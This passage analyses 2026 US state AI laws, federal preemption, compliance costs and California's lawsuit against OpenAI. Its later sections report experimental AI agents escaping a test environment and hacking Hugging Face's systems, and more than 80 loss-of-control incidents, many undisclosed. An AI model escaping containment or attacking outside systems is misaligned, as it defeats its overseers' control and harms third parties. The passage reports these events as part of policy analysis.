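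That leaves little room for agreement. Republicans would want some protection for developers from state rules, and Democrats would want duties with real penalties. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July offered roughly that, but Democrats now have less reason to accept its ceiling on state rules than they did before the election, and in November Trahan moved to a floor that states could exceed. A compromise might generally preserve stricter state laws but override them on a few technical matters, such as the format and deadline of incident reports, where different rules cost companies money without making anyone safer.

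If Congress cannot agree, California's laws stay in force. Deadlock therefore suits the states better than it suits developers, who would have to follow SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and whatever laws other legislatures pass in 2027. It would also mean that none of the emergency powers in these bills would exist, which is a problem for anyone who thinks only the federal government can stop a dangerous model.

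Republicans could still use the annual defence bill to preempt state AI laws before their majorities end in early January. No such proposal appears to have become public by early December, but a late addition is possible, since the previous year's attempt surfaced only a few weeks before negotiators settled the final text. It would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats could instead wait a month and write their own bill.

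## Compliance, cost and enforcement in 2026

No court or federal agency suspended the California laws that took effect in January during 2026, so companies had to follow them while the dispute continued. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) quotes a Hogan Lovells lawyer, who said in March that a company complying with a state law should keep doing so "until you see an injunction". The largest developers published the documents that the laws require, often in very general terms. California apparently brought no public case under SB 53 or AB 2013. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November under older consumer protection and nuisance law, which most preemption proposals would leave in force.

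### The training data summaries

The law firm Davis+Gilbert found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had posted AB 2013 summaries by 1 January 2026. xAI posted its summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued to block the law. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compared the summaries of the three companies that did not sue and judged Anthropic's the most detailed.

| Company | Posted | Content |
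|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | By 1 January 2026 | Tries to cover every item on the statute's list |
| OpenAI | By 1 January 2026 | General; mentions synthetic data and steps to reduce personal information |
| Google | By 1 January 2026 | One brief statement for all its generative AI services; says the data may include copyrighted material and consumer information |
| xAI | 30 December 2025 | Short; according to the company, it reveals no trade secrets |

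The study concluded that none of the three was specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data or copyright, or to help anyone change how companies train models. From Google's statement, a novelist could learn that the company might have used someone's books, but not whether it had used hers. The statement covers products from advertising to YouTube, so she also couldn't tell which of them this applies to.

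The statute requires only a "high-level summary". *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave little more than that. Whether a statement as broad as Google's is enough remains untested. California had not enforced the law when LawAI published its commentary on xAI's suit early in 2026, and it appears not to have done so since.

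These vague summaries also weaken one of California's arguments in xAI's appeal. The state defends the law partly by arguing that the summaries help people choose between models, but vague ones do that badly. xAI could argue that the state is compelling speech for very little benefit.

Much less is known about smaller companies. The law firm Goodwin advised businesses that build generative AI in-house, or materially modify another company's model, to check whether AB 2013 covers them. Nobody appears to have counted how many such businesses have posted a summary. Some probably haven't, since the statute names no enforcer and sets no penalty.

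### Safety frameworks and the problem of checking them

SB 53's main requirement is that developers publish a safety framework. This took less new work for the leading developers because Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published frameworks of some kind before the act took effect. Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage or loss of control by AI. OpenAI's commitments are in the Preparedness Framework it already used for its releases, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are.

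Breaking these promises became unlawful in January, but California still has to decide how detailed they must be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 and similar laws, lists this among the state's open choices, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incoming incident reports. Singer and colleagues expect the early choices to shape how California manages AI risks for years. One of them has joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, so their advice may well reach the people who make those choices.

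The theory behind the act, described in the report's title, is that the state should trust companies to design their own precautions, because they hold most of the technical knowledge, and then verify what they say. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" held by the attorney general.

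That prediction was fairly accurate. Both public allegations that a company had broken SB 53 in 2026 came from a small private watchdog that compared OpenAI's published promises with its published reports. An outsider can use this method to find that a document is missing, but not that a test was badly run.

After SB 53 became law, Attorney General Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

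### Evidence on cost

Complaints about a patchwork often start from the number of state laws. The tracking firm MultiState, cited by S&P Global, counted 145 AI-related laws enacted by states in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 that year, and the Transparency Coalition just over 70. The highest count is about twice the lowest, so the three groups must define an AI law differently.

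None of these numbers measures the burden on a company. A broad count can include rules for a state agency's own software, criminal bans on faked images and funding for a study, most of which don't require an AI developer to file anything. It also counts ten nearly identical laws separately, although a company could comply with all of them using one document.

A better measure would be what companies spend to comply with SB 53, but nobody in industry, state government or independent research appears to have published an estimate. Without one, neither supporters of preemption nor defenders of the act can show how much it costs companies.

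Some indirect evidence suggests that one more state law adds little to a large company's compliance burden. Bryan McGowan, who leads AI governance at the accounting firm KPMG, told S&P Global that most large companies build one programme around general standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, and do not tailor it to each state. KPMG had barely changed its own framework since 2023, despite thousands of proposed rule changes.

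McGowan sells this kind of advice, and he was speaking mainly about companies that use AI rather than those that train frontier models. He also said that designing a governance programme is fairly easy, but testing whether AI systems work as intended is much harder. KPMG had tested clients' systems and found safeguards that did not work. If he is right, the cost of complying with a law like SB 53 depends mostly on how much testing a company promises to do.

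If a developer hired 20 people solely to comply with SB 53, at $400,000 each a year, it would spend $8 million a year. That is 1.6% of $500 million, the revenue above which the full duties apply, and a much smaller share of the leading companies' revenue. This rough estimate leaves out any delay to releases, which matters more to the argument about China. OpenAI released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, about five weeks after the act took effect, so the act did not stop releases, but nobody knows whether some would have come sooner without it.

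AB 2013 matters more to small firms than SB 53, and the short summaries from large companies are reassuring. Google covered its whole range of generative AI services in one brief statement, so a start-up with a single product should be able to write its own without a legal department. That would change if a court or the attorney general demanded more detail.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, after its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request suggests that OpenAI did not find complying with the act ruinously expensive, although by then the company also had a reputation to repair.

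### How closely New York and Illinois match California

For frontier developers, the patchwork is mainly three laws, from California, New York and Illinois. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which the accounting firm KPMG (2026) says is based on the other two. All three rely mainly on mandated transparency. AEI, a conservative think tank, said in October that this was the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

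New York's rules differ from California's SB 53 mostly in degree. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. New York's maximum penalty also rises to $3 million for a repeat violation. A developer that reports everything within 72 hours would meet both deadlines, but it would still have to check whether each state's definition covers the incident and send two reports. New York's rules do not start until 1 January 2027, so no company had to comply with both laws in 2026.

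According to an analysis from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, many frontier developers will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere, so three similar laws would cost them only a little more than the strictest one alone. KPMG thought the states' requirements could become a national standard in practice if Congress did nothing.

This weakens the complaint about 50 conflicting regimes but strengthens the complaint that a few large states are governing everyone else. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, made the second complaint in February, when they asked the Commerce Department to put the RAISE Act on its list of onerous laws. They said the act's broad reach made New York a "de facto national regulator", S&P Global reported. If states keep copying one another, the industry may get a nearly uniform rule without an act of Congress.

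The three laws may not stay similar, because legislators can amend each one separately, and Michigan and Massachusetts have considered frontier bills of their own. So far those bills also centre on published safety frameworks, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* takes as a sign of an emerging consensus. A requirement in one state to withhold a model until it passes a test would be a much bigger departure than a shorter reporting deadline.

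### The complaints about OpenAI's releases

The first public allegation of an SB 53 violation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in early February 2026. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, meaning it might help someone do significant harm. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models against behavior such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

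OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

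This defence has two problems. First, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The second problem is the timing of the clarification. If it changed what the framework required, SB 53 obliged the company to publish a new version with a justification within 30 days. Otherwise the original wording still applied, and Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode did not find it ambiguous.

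Nobody has publicly resolved the dispute. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The episode exposed an awkward incentive in SB 53 for companies to write vague promises, which they can explain later, instead of precise ones that critics can measure them against. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called a violation "especially embarrassing" because the act lets companies choose their own plan and change it when they need to.

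The Midas Project made another complaint in September, about OpenAI's Astra models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that, according to the group, OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. This allegation should be easier to judge than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it depends on whether a document exists, not on how to read an ambiguous sentence.

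### An incident below SB 53's threshold

California said that the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A large number of OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems over about two and a half days, which many people would have expected an AI safety law to cover.

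That is unsurprising, because under the act's definitions a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. Wiener thought Newsom was wrong to prefer the act to Wiener's earlier, stricter bill.

California learned how common such incidents were through an investigation instead. Bonta's office announced the investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI then acknowledged losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, only 27 of which it had publicly disclosed. SB 53 did not require the company to report any of these incidents unless they involved an injury or another of the act's triggers.

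This is the clearest evidence so far of a gap in the act. It also gives supporters of a federal law an argument, because the FRONTIER Act would count a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. But California could close the gap by amending one definition.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without enough oversight. It says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

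The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading people. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but the state alleges that it broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The state also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents it knew about.

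OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Other laboratories have reported similar incidents. This may show that the problem is hard to solve, but it does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its precautions.

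The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance provisions of the 1872 civil code, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance provisions let officials act against a person or company that interferes with rights the whole community shares. At his press conference, Bonta compared AI to cars and toys and said the law was simple: "don’t build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

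The state could still try to rely on a breach of SB 53, because a practice that breaks another law is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But the opening allegations do not cite the act, even where they come close to its subject. The charge that OpenAI broke its own policies resembles an SB 53 violation, although SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, not every internal rule. Using the older laws also lets Bonta avoid an argument over whether the risk from the July attack was catastrophic in the act's narrow sense.

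The penalties also differ. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, while the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts sometimes count one violation for each person a false statement reached, and 100,000 misled users would bring the penalty to $250 million per defendant. The state is also seeking any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations.

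An injunction would probably matter more than the money. The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. An order could set specific requirements for how OpenAI isolates and monitors experimental models, which SB 53 leaves to the company to decide.

### What the suit means for preemption

Most of the 2025 and 2026 federal proposals would not have stopped this lawsuit, because they exempted state laws that apply to businesses generally. Even if Congress preempted SB 53 entirely, OpenAI would probably still have to answer Bonta's complaint.

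Other plaintiffs have done the same. Florida, which has no equivalent of SB 53, sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's dangers to its users. The attorney general brought claims under the state's deceptive practices law and for public nuisance, and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, advocacy groups including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a California court for an injunction over autonomous cyberattacks and similar incidents. Unlike Bonta, the groups can use that law only if they have lost money or property, a requirement that has applied to private plaintiffs since 2004.

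General law does not make SB 53 redundant, because prosecutors can normally use general law only after something has gone wrong or a company has misled people. In this case, OpenAI's alleged evasions also slowed the state. The documents SB 53 requires in advance may even help such cases, since a company's conduct is easier to compare with a published promise than with a remark in an interview.

Federal law is more likely to override the remedies than the claims. If a state judge told OpenAI how to build its test environments, the company could argue that the order in effect regulated AI development. That argument might succeed under the White House framework, which would stop states from regulating development. A court might also find that such an order obstructed a federal safety law, as the Supreme Court found that the airbag claim against Honda did. Anthropic's October draft bill would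 have gone further and stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The suit therefore makes preempting SB 53 alone less valuable to companies. They would avoid some reports and a penalty of up to $1 million, but judges and juries in 50 states could still decide, case by case, whether their testing was reasonable. A clear federal duty of care might be worth more to them, especially if complying with it counted as a defence. Most of the recent bills offer companies smaller concessions than this.

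### Whether federal pressure slowed the states

No full count of state AI laws passed in 2026 appears to be available yet, so we can't compare the total with the 145 passed in 2025. Legislators introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills in 2026, but most bills never become law. Individual states provide better evidence.

Federal pressure had no obvious effect in California, where Newsom signed at least six AI bills in September 2026. A veto would have been weak evidence that the pressure worked, because he had vetoed Wiener's first safety bill in 2024, well before the order. Illinois also passed its frontier AI law in 2026.

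Federal pressure seems to have worked better on Republicans. Utah's frontier bill stalled after the White House called it unfixable, and Florida's House refused to take up DeSantis's proposals. In both cases the White House's influence came from party loyalty, not legal power over the state. Florida's speaker may also have opposed the proposals on principle.

Federal action probably sped up Colorado's retreat from its AI Act, but that retreat was already under way. The state replaced the act weeks after the Justice Department joined the suit against it. However, the legislature had already postponed the act in 2025, months before Trump signed the order, and employers and technology companies had complained about it from the start.

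California's persistence has other explanations too. By September, the federal government had not carried out most of its threats. It had apparently neither published the Commerce Department's list nor sued over any California AI law. Newsom could not run for governor again and had little to gain from appeasing a president he opposed on almost everything. The July incident may also have helped bills pass their final votes, although legislators had introduced most of them months earlier.
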